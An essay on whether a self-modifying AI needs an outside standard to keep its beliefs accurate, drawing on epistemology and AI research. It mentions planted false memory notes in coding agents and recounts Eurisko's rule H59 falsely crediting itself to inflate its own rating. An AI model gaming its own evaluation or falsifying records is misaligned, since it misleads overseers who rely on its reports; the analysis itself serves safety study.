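# Whether a self-modifying AI needs an outside standard for its own beliefs

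## The worry, the reply and the terms they need

A self-modifying system changes its own code, weights, memory or beliefs, or builds a successor, a later version that replaces it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion of writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. A system that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite whatever it uses to tell its sound contents from its damaged ones. Some writers conclude that such a system needs a fixed standard outside its current beliefs. Others think its current beliefs can serve as that standard, as people's beliefs seem to.

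Coding assistants already face a small version of the problem. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes how GitHub's programming agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) keep notes for later use. Each note holds a fact, the reason it matters, and citations to the lines of code that support it. In one example, the fact is that a version number must match in the client library, the server and the documentation. By the time an agent reads the note, a developer may have changed the code or abandoned the branch in which the note was true. Somebody may also have planted a false note. What should the agent compare the note with?

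GitHub's system instructs the agent to open the lines of code that a note cites. If the lines contradict the note, the agent stores a corrected one, and if they support it and the note is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. GitHub's engineers tested this by planting notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradiction and corrected the note in every case. GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, the current product documentation, describes the same check.

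This is an easy case because the agent can edit its notes but not the instruction to check them, which arrives from GitHub with the prompt, and it can check them against the code. Even here the separation is imperfect, since the agent also writes code and some of the lines it consults may be its own earlier work. The question gets hard when the system can also edit the instruction to check, and harder still when it has nothing outside itself to read.

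### Four things to check an entry against

A mind's reference standard is whatever it compares its contents with to decide whether they are as they should be. The agent has four candidates for this standard.

The AI could check a note against itself, which is what happens when the note's own claim to be true is taken as evidence for it. In the essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet is correct by its own standard, but a real helium atom is lighter by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁴.

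Or it could compare the note with its other notes, as a mind might compare one belief with the rest. This tests coherence, meaning how well a set of beliefs fits together. The note can fail this test, unlike the sheet's test, because a second note might record that the documentation no longer carries a version number. But two notes from the same mistaken session will probably agree.

A protected earlier copy would be a backup from last month that the agent cannot write to. Comparing the note with the backup shows whether the note has changed, but not whether the change was damage or learning. If the developers have since added the version number to a fourth file, the backup is out of date even though it is undamaged.

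The last candidate is the world as the agent meets it through new evidence, which here means the cited lines as they stand today. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the environment they reason about, points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The agent has to check the world piece by piece, and this takes judgement. Some part of the agent must read the lines and decide that they contradict the note, and a thorough enough self-modifier could rewrite that part too.

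An external standard is one that the mind's current beliefs do not determine. Examples include a protected copy, new evidence, proof checkers and other people.

### The worry as an argument

1. A mind's contents stay correct only if the mind compares them with a standard.
2. A mind that can rewrite everything in itself can rewrite its standard.
3. Comparing current beliefs with themselves always succeeds.
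4. Some self-modifications introduce errors.

So errors accumulate, and the mind does not see them.

A real case supports premise 2. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Douglas Lenat at Stanford built Eurisko, a program that looked for new concepts and new rules of thumb for finding them. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes its concepts as boxes with slots. One slot, called Worth, held the program's own rating of the concept, up to a maximum of about 1,000. In a war game about fleets of ships, the concept Energy Gun began at 500 and sank to 100 after simulated battles showed how cheaply armour stopped it. Eurisko stored its rules of thumb in the same kind of box, so it could rate and rewrite them too.

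One of the first rules that Eurisko produced, H59, climbed to a Worth of 999. Lenat (1983) recounts in *EURISKO* that he had to watch the rule closely to see why. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. Lenat found this kind of behavior hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small layer of code where the program could not modify it.

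This is one anecdote about one program, and it supports the worry only in part. H59 fed the rating system false records rather than rewriting it, and people watching the program noticed the error. Those people were outside the program, however, and Lenat describes another bug that was stopped by luck instead. Eurisko came up with a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted, and that rule happened to be among the first it deleted. As for premise 4, bugs followed whenever Eurisko altered its own control code.

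Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, helps specify how much a system must be able to rewrite before premise 2 applies. Koch separates the rules a system runs on, the mechanism that changes those rules, and the criterion that decides which changes to keep. In ordinary machine learning, the network's weights are rules, the optimizer is the mechanism, and the loss function (the score that training is meant to lower) is the criterion. A system can keep rewriting its weights without changing the criterion. Once it does revise the criterion, it runs into what Koch calls the evaluative lock. Either the system used the old criterion to select the new one, in which case the old one still governed the change, or it used some further criterion, whose origin then needs explaining. Koch's view is that any definite choice between changes needs some criterion that stays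 fixed during the choice, even if the system revises that criterion later. Premise 2 still stands, but it is less dramatic than it sounds, because the mind can replace every standard it has, though not all in the same act of judgement.

Koch found no uncontroversial example of an artificial system that revises its own criterion, but designs are moving in that direction. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the name "self-evolving" for agents that decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. Such agents can generally also change parts of the rule that generates their changes.

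Premise 3 is trivially true of the sheet of paper, but much less clearly true of a large set of beliefs, where one belief can count against another. The worry needs the stronger reading, on which a mind that consults only its current beliefs will find nothing wrong, or nothing that matters. Stuart Armstrong, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, gives a reason to take that reading seriously for values. Suppose someone revises their moral views until they no longer want to change them. If they mistakenly drop one of two conflicting values along the way, the rest become easier to reconcile. Because consistency is the only test for stopping, the process ends sooner, and the dropped value is unlikely to come back.

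The step from the premises to the conclusion is also open to dispute. Yampolskiy supports it by analogy with mutations. Bugs that do not hurt a program's performance are very hard to detect, so they can pass from one generation to the next and build on each other until the program malfunctions, breaks down or misjudges the quality of its successors. The last outcome fits the worry best, because by then the standard itself is damaged. Yampolskiy raises this as a concern and gives no measurements. In what follows, this process is called drift, meaning change in a mind's contents that builds up over many steps without any evidence or reason calling for it.

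Against this, Sengupta (2026) argues in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that breaking a theorem's assumption "voids its certificate but does not negate its conclusion". An agent that produces its own training data and evaluator runs in a closed loop, because it proposes the changes, sets the targets and judges success. Most theorems about learning assume that some of these are fixed from outside, but some loops settle down even when that assumption fails. Sengupta cites a 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues on models that shift the data they later learn from. For well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly a change in the model shifts the data, γ is the least curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast its slope can change. So premises 1 to 4 are not enough to establish the conclusion. One also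 has to show that the errors compound faster than the process damps them.

### The reply

People have no fixed master copy either, and most of them stay sane.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives the philosophical version of the reply. A person deciding whether to trust their own brain can consider how well it has worked on different problems and how natural selection produced it. Its evolutionary origin gives reasons for some confidence, but also for doubt, since the brain evolved for the savanna, not for mathematics. The person has to use that same brain to weigh the evidence. "What else could I possibly use?" Yudkowsky asks. Even letting a computer program answer the question would be the person's own decision. In the essay's example, people who lose their religion notice, while still believers, that nobody answers their prayers, without first clearing their minds of everything they believe.

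Yudkowsky therefore rejects the picture behind premise 3, in which a mind examining itself only checks a list against the same list. A mind can judge one of its principles by the others, find that it fails, change it, and look again with the improved set. He distinguishes this from declaring some assumption beyond question, which is what happens in the sheet of paper example.

It is uncertain how far the human case applies to a self-modifying AI, because premise 2 concerns minds that can rewrite everything in themselves, and people cannot. Koch observes that even a person with a complete map of their own neural connections would have no way to alter a particular synapse directly. People may stay sane because their current beliefs are a good enough standard, because they cannot directly change most of how their minds work, or because other people and the world keep correcting them. The fact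 that most people stay sane is consistent with all three explanations, but neuroscience and psychology have evidence on each.

### Staying the same, approving of oneself, being right

Both sides talk about a mind "staying correct" or "staying sane". Such phrases combine three different questions: whether the mind stays the same, whether it endorses itself, and whether it is right.

The question of sameness is whether a system remains the same system over time. Perrier (2026) points out in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that people settle this for ordinary software from outside, with version histories, cryptographic checks and institutional records, and for human beings by biological and social continuity. These methods become doubtful when a system can edit the tests used to recognise it. Perrier treats an update as an operation U, and a criterion of identity as an operation Π that picks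 out the part of the system whose survival counts as the system's survival. The criterion survives the update if UΠ = ΠU, meaning that picking out the part and then updating it gives the same result as updating the whole and then picking out the part. If the only Π that passes is one that picks out everything or nothing, the update preserves no part that could mark the result as the same system. The equation does not involve truth, so a system can satisfy it while keeping a false belief through many updates.

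Self-endorsement has a more developed vocabulary. A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent, given the choice, builds only successors that also have the feature. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the stock example of a machine that wants only paperclips. It builds only successors that want only paperclips, since others would make fewer of them. Reflective consistency is weaker, because it requires an agent to approve of successors like itself but allows it to approve of different ones too. Yudkowsky's example is a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 10, the satisficer approves of building a copy of itself with an expected utility of 12. It also approves of building a maximizer,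 which always takes the best option it can find, with an expected utility of 40. The satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it may build a successor that makes decisions differently.

An agent can require more or less evidence before it approves a successor. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that approve a change to themselves only when they can find a suitable proof.

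A belief is right to the extent that it is accurate. Accuracy is how well it matches the world, not how well it matches other beliefs or its own earlier version. Self-endorsement differs from accuracy most clearly in the case of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, compare two AIs. One keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, and it has reason to fix this because good predictions help with almost any goal. The other wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects on that goal, it finds that pursuing it leads to such cheesecakes, which it wants, so it keeps the goal.

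That is reassuring only for beliefs that behave like predictions about biology, and not all do. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), also by Yudkowsky, argues that a self-improving AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably come to understand it, but that an agent's priors, the probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence, behave more like the cheesecakes. An agent that reasons from a given prior prefers successors with the same prior, or with that prior updated on the evidence since. Two agents with different priors can each endorse themselves, read the same evidence differently, and have no tendency to converge.

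It is easy to mistake an answer to one of the three questions for an answer to another. If a backup matches bit for bit, an engineer may take that as proof that the contents are good, when it proves only that they are the same. "Stable" sounds like praise, but Yudkowsky's definition includes a reminder that a stable system need not be good, since a reflectively stable paperclip machine would be bad for everyone else. The reply makes a similar mistake if it starts from people who recognise and endorse themselves from one day to the next and concludes that their beliefs are reliable. The worry is open to the same confusion, because "correct" in premise 1 could mean unaltered or accurate. If it means unaltered, a protected copy is the only standard a mind needs, and anything the mind genuinely learns will count as damage. If it means accurate, a protected copy can only preserve whatever accuracy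 the mind had when the copy was made.

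## Checking beliefs with the beliefs one already has

The third premise of the worry is that comparing current beliefs with themselves always succeeds. The best-known argument for it comes from section 258 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who concentrates on a certain sensation, picks the sign "S" for it, and writes S in a calendar on each day that it returns. The diarist cannot put the meaning of S into words, and nobody else can know what it stands for. When the diarist has a feeling and writes S again, the only way to check whether that is correct is to ask whether the feeling seems like the earlier one. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that the word "right" has no use here.

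The natural answer is to check one memory with another, which Wittgenstein argues in section 265 works only if someone could test whether the second memory is correct. His example is a traveller who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by remembering how the page of the timetable looked. If no one could test the remembered page, the traveller is like a reader who doubts a story in the morning paper and buys more copies of the same paper to check it.

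Two nearby remarks extend the point. An engineer who only imagines load-testing a bridge has not tested it. A person can look at a clock to learn the time, but can also turn the hand until its position seems right. The clock is the closest of these cases to a self-modifying mind, which can change any standard it keeps inside itself.

Philosophers disagree about what the diary passage proves. *Five Private Language Arguments* (Law 2007) lists five main interpretations, only some of which depend on tying a claim's meaning to a way of checking it. The worry would get the most support from the reading on which the diarist may misremember what S meant and nothing could ever correct the mistake. Critics of that reading replied that people also misremember public things, so the argument would undermine ordinary language too.

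The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* rejects the memory reading, which was long the usual one. A fallible memory is still useful if there was something definite to remember. The diarist's problem is that the original act of naming may never have settled how to use S, and a later memory cannot create the fact it is supposed to record. On this view, a person who grew up alone on an island could still invent a language, because the island exists regardless of what the islander thinks. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew the more radical lesson that no fact about an individual settles what they mean by any word, and that only a community's agreement lets people say that someone means one thing rather than another.

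If the Stanford entry is right, the diary has little direct bearing on a mind whose notes concern version numbers or doors, because a door is locked or unlocked whether or not anyone remembers it. In section 270, Wittgenstein also connects the diary to something that can be checked. The diarist discovers that S goes with a rise in blood pressure on a measuring instrument. The entries then have a use and can be wrong about blood pressure, and it no longer matters whether the private feeling was "really" the same each time.

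Section 265 applies here, but only as the conditional claim that a second memory cannot confirm the first if nothing could test the second. The comparison with newspapers understates what the traveller can learn from memory. A memory of the departure time and a memory of how the page looked can disagree, unlike copies of one edition, which come off the same press. When the two memories disagree, the traveller learns that at least one of them is wrong.

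### A locked door

Someone on a train wonders whether the front door is locked, and has a clear picture of turning the key. Suppose that without this picture they would have given even odds that the door is locked, and that such a picture is four times as likely to come to mind if the door is locked as if it is not. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, they multiply their even odds by four. This gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent probability, that the door is locked.

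Checking a belief against itself is like checking a remembered picture by recalling it again. The picture comes back just as readily if it is false as if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that it is true don't change.

The passenger then tries to remember where the keys are. Suppose people who have locked the door remember the keys being in their coat pocket nine times out of ten, and people who have not locked it remember this three times out of ten. In the remaining cases, both groups remember seeing the keys on the kitchen table. If the passenger remembers the pocket, the odds that they locked the door rise to 12 to 1, about 92 per cent. If they remember the table, the odds fall to 4 to 7, about 36 per cent. The passenger has compared one belief with another without leaving the train or receiving any news from home, and the comparison could have lowered their confidence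 that they locked the door. So premise 3 is false of a set of memories, at least when the memories have different sources.

That condition matters a great deal. If the passenger's mind fills in both pictures from its usual morning routine, they will agree whether or not the door is locked, and the second will add no more evidence than another copy of the same newspaper. A mind that edits its own memory could cause this problem with the best intentions. If it noticed that its memory of the keys on the table conflicted with its memory of the locked door, and changed the first to make them consistent, its memories would fit together better but be less useful as a check.

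Philosophers have worked out exactly how much agreement is worth. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story very probable, but only if each witness has some credibility to start with. Lewis thought the same of memories. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough and that the witnesses needed no credibility at all. Erik Olsson sets out a proof that bears on the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2025). Let A be the story, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports of it. Assume that once it is settled whether A is true, neither report affects the probability of the other. Assume also that each report is worthless alone:

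P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).

It follows that P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), so the two reports together are worthless as well. In the passenger's terms, a worthless report has a ratio of 1, and the ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of worthless reports still has a combined ratio of 1. Ten independent reports with a ratio of only 2 each would multiply the odds by 1,024. Lewis was right on the standard definitions of independence and worthlessness, which this argument uses, although Michael Huemer, who published an early version of it in 1997, later decided that it misdescribed both. Agreement among memories can therefore increase their credibility only if they already have some individually.

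The passenger gets home and tries the handle. Suppose a locked door opens once in a thousand tries because the latch is worn, and an unlocked one jams twice in a hundred. If the door stays shut, the odds that it was locked rise from 12:1 to about 600:1. If it opens, the probability that it was locked drops to about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and with a better memory and a less reliable door, the updated odds would be closer to the earlier ones. But whether the door opens would still depend on the bolt. The door would have behaved the same way if the passenger had remembered the morning differently, or had rewritten every memory on the way home.

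### Neurath's boat

Even so, the passenger has to notice that the door stayed shut, and believe it. A mind can't use an observation until it becomes one of the mind's beliefs, and the mind must then decide how far to trust it. In the 1930s, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank while they stand on the others, but they have no dry dock in which to take the whole ship apart and start again with sound timber.

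The theory of knowledge that goes with this picture is coherentism, on which a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest. Another version of the Stanford entry contrasts the ship with the older picture of knowledge as a building on foundations. Coherentism answers an old puzzle. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason needs a further reason, the chain either goes on forever, stops at something without a reason, or returns to where it began. BonJour argued in 1985 that the puzzle wrongly assumes a chain. On his view, justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by being part of that system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* counts coherentism as a minority position, except in the theory of moral knowledge.

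Critics of coherentism raise the isolation objection: coherence is a relation between beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be highly coherent and still be completely cut off from reality. A related objection is that for any coherent system there could be others, just as coherent, that contradict it, such as the fictional worlds a careful novelist can invent.

Mathematical results from the 2000s further weaken the case for coherentism. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann looked for a measure of coherence on which the more coherent of two sets of reports is always at least as likely to be true, other things being equal. They found pairs of sets where one is more likely to be true if the sources are poor, and the other if they are good. No measure based only on what the reports claim can rank such pairs correctly in both cases, and Olsson proved a similar theorem by another route. Coherence may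 still be a useful rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, when coherence was higher, the probability of truth was usually higher too. Incoherence is also often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

BonJour replied to the isolation objection that some beliefs arise without the system choosing them. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* reproduces an example in which a person looks at a desk and finds that they believe, without inferring it from anything, that there is a red book on it, of a certain size and shade. BonJour called such beliefs cognitively spontaneous. The world causes them, and the system justifies them using its other beliefs about how often spontaneous beliefs of that kind have turned out true. BonJour added an Observation Requirement, under which a system of beliefs about the world must contain spontaneous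 beliefs that the system itself judges likely to be true.

BonJour later gave up this reply, though it seems to meet the worry because a spontaneous belief can surprise the system. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) concedes that an invented system can include the claim that it receives spontaneous beliefs, along with an excellent invented record of their accuracy. He had said that such a system would not stay coherent once somebody believed and applied it. But to know whether spontaneous beliefs are really occurring, the believer needs some awareness of them beyond more beliefs about them, and a strict coherentist cannot appeal to that. In *Reply to BonJour*, Susan Haack (1997) distinguishes two meanings of the Observation Requirement. It could require the system to contain beliefs that it has input from experience, in which case a system with no input can satisfy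 it. Or it could require the system really to have such input, in which case justification no longer depends on relations among beliefs alone, and the theory is no longer coherentist.

Haack's distinction is an engineering problem for a mind that can write to its own memory. Such a mind may label some of its entries "observed", but the label is itself an entry that the mind can write. Eurisko had a weakness of this kind. Its rule H59 added its own name to the discoverers of other rules' good ideas, so the records of origin looked in order but were false. Coherence can still be useful. BonJour and Haack both kept a large place for it in their later views, and so did Lewis, provided that some of the beliefs come from the world.

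### Using a source to vouch for itself

The American philosopher William Alston named the underlying problem "epistemic circularity" in 1986. An argument that a source is reliable is epistemically circular when a person has to rely on that source to accept the argument's premises. For example, someone who wants to show that eyesight is reliable might list occasions when there seemed to be a cup on the table and there was one, and conclude that eyesight is usually right. The conclusion is not among the premises, so a logician would not call the argument circular, but the person knows there was a cup only by looking.

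Alston thought that such an argument can justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable. But an unreliable source can also have such an argument in its favor. A fortune-teller who checks each reading of a crystal ball by consulting the ball again will build up a perfect record. Eyesight, unlike the ball, can at least fail its own test, since an oar that looks bent in the water looks straight out of it. Still, Alston's condition requires the source to be reliable, and a person's belief that it is reliable does not make it so. The deciding fact therefore lies outside the argument, as Haack also found.

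Yudkowsky accepts the circularity and argues that there is no alternative to it. In a 2008 essay, he denies that one could start from nothing and persuade a listener who has no assumptions, since no argument will convince a rock. Even a listener with no opinions would need to be able to reason from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" to follow the first step. He also argues that a mind with good methods gains nothing by setting them aside for the hardest question it faces, borrowing a maxim from the physicist E. T. Jaynes that a calculation should always use all the information available.

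This view grew out of thinking about AI. In the companion essay *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky explains that talk of using induction (learning from past cases what to expect of new ones) to judge induction refers to an AI considering whether to rewrite the part of its code that does induction. He argues that the AI should study that part with all its usual methods, as it would any other machine, and that if nobody would want it to delete its induction, then no sound philosophy should imply that induction is unjustifiable.

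The essay also gives an example of a principle that was improved this way. To a human brain, an angry Thor seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. People who preferred simple explanations learned a lot about nature, and what they learned led them to measure simplicity mathematically. By that measure, the equations are simpler. They used the old principle to find the facts that corrected it, as Neurath's sailors stand on one plank to replace another.

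Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it. In the same way, a mind's approval of itself does not show that it is right, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does. Agreement should come as a by-product of trying to map the city accurately.

### The anti-inductor

A reasoner can go wrong even when evidence keeps arriving, because what it expects next also depends on the beliefs it started with. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay starts with an example in which someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. A person who began by thinking that every proportion of red was equally likely would use Laplace's rule of succession and put the probability that the next ball is red at (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. A person who began by thinking that the urn held ten red and ten white balls would put it at 7/11, because seven of the eleven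 remaining balls would be red. So the first person expects white and the second expects red, although both saw the same draws. The second person's starting belief isn't unreasonable, because some urns are like that.

Now take a mind that treats everything in roughly the second way, and expects whatever has happened often to be less likely next time. One way to build it is to turn Laplace's rule upside down. After s mornings on which the sun rose and f on which it did not, the mind gives a sunrise tomorrow the probability

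(f + 1)/(s + f + 2).

After a thousand sunrises and no failures, the mind's rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,002 that the sun will rise tomorrow. The sun rises anyway. Suppose the mind then reviews the rule, using the rule itself because that is how it reasons. The rule has failed a thousand times and never succeeded, so the same formula gives a probability of 1,001 in 1,002 that it will work tomorrow. Each failure makes the mind more confident in the rule. Yudkowsky imagines such beings answering "it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep using a method that never works.

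The formula contains no contradiction, since it assigns a definite probability to every possible run of mornings and those probabilities add up to 1. A mind that preferred complicated theories to simple ones would have more trouble. If there are infinitely many theories, with only finitely many at each level of complexity, their probabilities cannot keep rising with complexity and still add up to 1. That preference is possible if the list of theories is finite. In practice, a mind may not be able to be anti-inductive about everything. The one above expects the sun to depart from its past pattern, but relies on its own memory and arithmetic to work as they did yesterday.

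This case is awkward for both sides of the dispute. The mind examines itself with its current beliefs, as the reply recommends, and becomes more confident in a terrible rule. It also has an external standard, since the sun rises whatever the mind believes, but it observes the sunrise every morning and draws the wrong lesson. New evidence corrects only a mind that already has some tendency to learn from evidence. A mind without that tendency may still approve of its own beliefs, as minds with other sets of beliefs may.

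Yudkowsky again answers by appealing to evolution. He argues that human beings are not random minds, and that natural selection would soon have removed any creature that reasoned like this. This seems a good answer for people, but it relies on the world having shaped their minds before they began to reflect. A self-modifying mind might inherit the same advantage from its training, but would keep it only as long as its changes to itself preserved it.

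Critics object that this defence would license any closed system. A religious believer could say that God gave people faith, so faith is trustworthy, and could invite the sceptic to use faith to examine faith. Yudkowsky raises this example himself. But anything that casts doubt on a scripture casts the same doubt on its claim to be reliable, so that claim cannot rescue it. If the scripture had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry existed, its account of its own origin would deserve consideration, because it would have succeeded on a matter that people can check separately, which a closed system has not done.

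This defence works for a believer who is willing to count failures, but not for the anti-inductor, who treats a method's past failures as a reason to trust it. Another form of the objection is that Yudkowsky also relies on an article of faith, since the instruction to question everything in order to "win" leaves the goal of winning unquestioned. Yudkowsky wants to distinguish reflection that examines one's own methods from plain circular argument, but admits in *My Kind of Reflection* to not having formalised the exact difference yet. Without a formal test, someone defending a closed system can call any circular argument reflection. The defence is best read as advice to a mind that started out reasonably well. It gives a mind that started badly no way to discover this, though it is hard to see what could, since that same mind would have to apply the test.

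### Beliefs that no update can refute

An onlooker can see the anti-inductor's predictions fail. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, describe a belief that its holder can test forever without finding an inconsistency. They build it using self-reference, which the logician Kurt Gödel used in the 1930s to show that a consistent theory of arithmetic must leave some truths unproved. Gödel encoded statements as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about itself. Pavlovic and Pavlovic use self-reference for the opposite purpose. They argue that if a theory can change over time, one can construct it so that every future version agrees with what the present version predicted. They call such a framework belief-complete.

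The construction needs a process and a language. The process, q, has a state x that may be hidden. Given an input a, it moves to a new state x′ and produces an output b. The language can be any full programming language with an interpreter. A belief is a program in that language. Running it on an input gives a predicted output and the belief to hold next.

Normally a belief of this kind can fail in two ways. It may predict the wrong output, or it may lead to a next belief that does not fit the new state. Write B(x) for the belief that explains state x. Pavlovic and Pavlovic prove that for any q there is a way of choosing B such that running B(x) on a always yields

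B(x′) together with b.

B can be built from a program Q that takes three inputs: a program p, a state x and an ordinary input a. Q runs the process on x and a to get x′ and b. It then outputs b and a new program, which is p with p itself and x′ filled in as its first two inputs. B(x) is Q with its own text filled in as the first input and x as the second. When B(x) runs, Q receives itself as p, so the new program is Q with Q and x′ filled in, which is B(x′), the belief that fits the new state. The same happens at every later step.

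Suppose someone believes that each person has a hidden store of luck, and that people spend some on good days and save some up on bad days. The state is the amount in store, the input is the kind of day, and the output is the verdict, "spent" or "saved". Each evening, the believer updates their estimate of the store and compares it with the estimate the theory predicted. This check cannot fail, whatever the day was like, because the theory is the only way anyone can estimate the store.

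Pavlovic and Pavlovic prove a related result for beliefs that affect what happens. No matter how the outcome depends on the explanation people hold, some explanation correctly predicts the outcome of holding it. Their example is a social network that had to persuade its first users that most of their friends had already joined. Such a belief may start out false and become true, so it is a better guide to how things will turn out than to how they were at the start.

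The theorem about unfalsifiable beliefs guarantees that B will agree with q. This is harmless if q describes the world correctly, because B is then a good model and should never fail. It is a problem when q is wrong and the mind's only view of the state is its own explanation of it. Even then, an outsider can compare the outputs with an independent record, if the outputs concern something an outsider can see. An outsider can't check the luck theory this way because its verdicts don't concern anything observable.

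Pavlovic and Pavlovic suggest that automated learners are likely to converge on theories of this kind. But they have tried their constructions only on toy examples, and a proof that such beliefs exist does not show that learning leads to them. Ordinary memories are not built this way, so finding the keys on the kitchen table can show that a memory of leaving them elsewhere was wrong. But a mind that could rewrite both its explanations and the rule it uses to compare them would have everything the construction requires.

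## Why a set of beliefs rates itself best

A mind that can rewrite its standard may not want to, and premise 2 of the worry covers only the ability. The standard can drift only if the mind changes it by accident or decides to change it. To decide, the mind must compare the old standard with a new one, and unless something outside takes part, it has to make that comparison using its current beliefs.

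In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the American philosopher David Lewis considers how to choose between inductive methods, which are systematic ways of letting evidence settle how strongly to believe things. Anyone choosing would like the most accurate method, but can only estimate how accurate each one is, and making that estimate takes an inductive method. Lewis compares the chooser to a shopper faced with several consumer magazines, each of which ranks the consumer magazines. The shopper has to know which magazine to believe before the rankings are any help. Lewis calls a method immodest if someone who uses it to estimate accuracy will find no rival more accurate than the method itself.

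Immodesty is easy to achieve, since even the fortune-teller's crystal ball has it. But someone who trusts a method without it will estimate that a rival is more accurate, and so ought to switch to the rival. If the rival also rates another method as more accurate than itself, they ought to switch again, and they can stop only when they reach an immodest method. Lewis therefore treats immodesty as necessary for stable trust in a method, but not as a sufficient reason to trust it. If a mind that deliberately revises its own methods ever settles on one, that method will rate itself best.

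How many methods pass this test? Lewis tried it on a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose things come in k kinds, and someone has seen a sample of s things, of which sᵢ belong to kind i. Carnap's methods give the next thing the following probability of belonging to kind i:

(sᵢ + λ/k)/(s + λ).

The number λ measures caution. It has the same effect as adding λ imaginary things to the sample, split equally among the kinds. For the urn that yielded three red balls and six white ones, the probability of red is 4/11 with λ = 2, as in Laplace's rule. It is the plain proportion, 1/3, with λ = 0, and almost exactly 1/2 with a very large λ, whatever colors the nine balls were.

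Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimating how common each kind is, and proved that exactly one λ is immodest for any given sample, so requiring immodesty selects a single method. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that λ is 0, and a person who has drawn a single red ball must then be certain that the next one will be red. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, and preferred to give up the measure of accuracy rather than immodesty.

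Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, reports a repair by Stephen Spielman, who held that an estimate of a method's accuracy should ignore situations the evidence has already ruled out. Spielman proved that with this change every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence. So λ = 0 is no longer special, but immodesty no longer helps anyone choose a method, because it holds for methods that learn from evidence hastily, cautiously or hardly at all.

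### The arithmetic of staying put

The same thing happens with a single belief. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of teaching notes, describes several ways to penalise a forecast. One is the Brier score, (Y − q)², where q is the forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, that an event will happen, and Y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

Suppose a mind has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, and is considering whether to overwrite this with some other number q. By its own lights, the expected penalty is

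0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

A mind with credence 0.7 in a claim expects a squared-error penalty of 0.21 if it keeps that credence, and 0.25 if it moves to either 0.5 or 0.9. In general, a mind with credence p that moves to q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the mind expects any change to make its score worse.

A mind with a credence of 0.2 reasons in the same way. It expects a penalty of 0.16 if it keeps that credence and 0.41 if it moves to 0.7. The first mind expects 0.46 from moving to 0.2, so neither would switch to the other's credence. If it rains on seven out of ten such days, the first mind will average a penalty of 0.21, as it expected, and the second will average 0.46, nearly three times what it expected. Each mind is stable because its own calculation favors its current credence, even though at most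 one of the two is accurate.

Whether a set of beliefs rates itself best depends on the scoring rule. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) explains that a rule is strictly proper if anyone who holds a credence expects it to score better than any other. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute penalty, |Y − q|, is not. Here q is the credence in rain, and Y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. An AI with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if it stays at 0.7 and 0.30 if it becomes certain of rain. It would therefore rewrite its credence to 1, a drift that no evidence called for, and stay there because it would then expect a penalty of zero.

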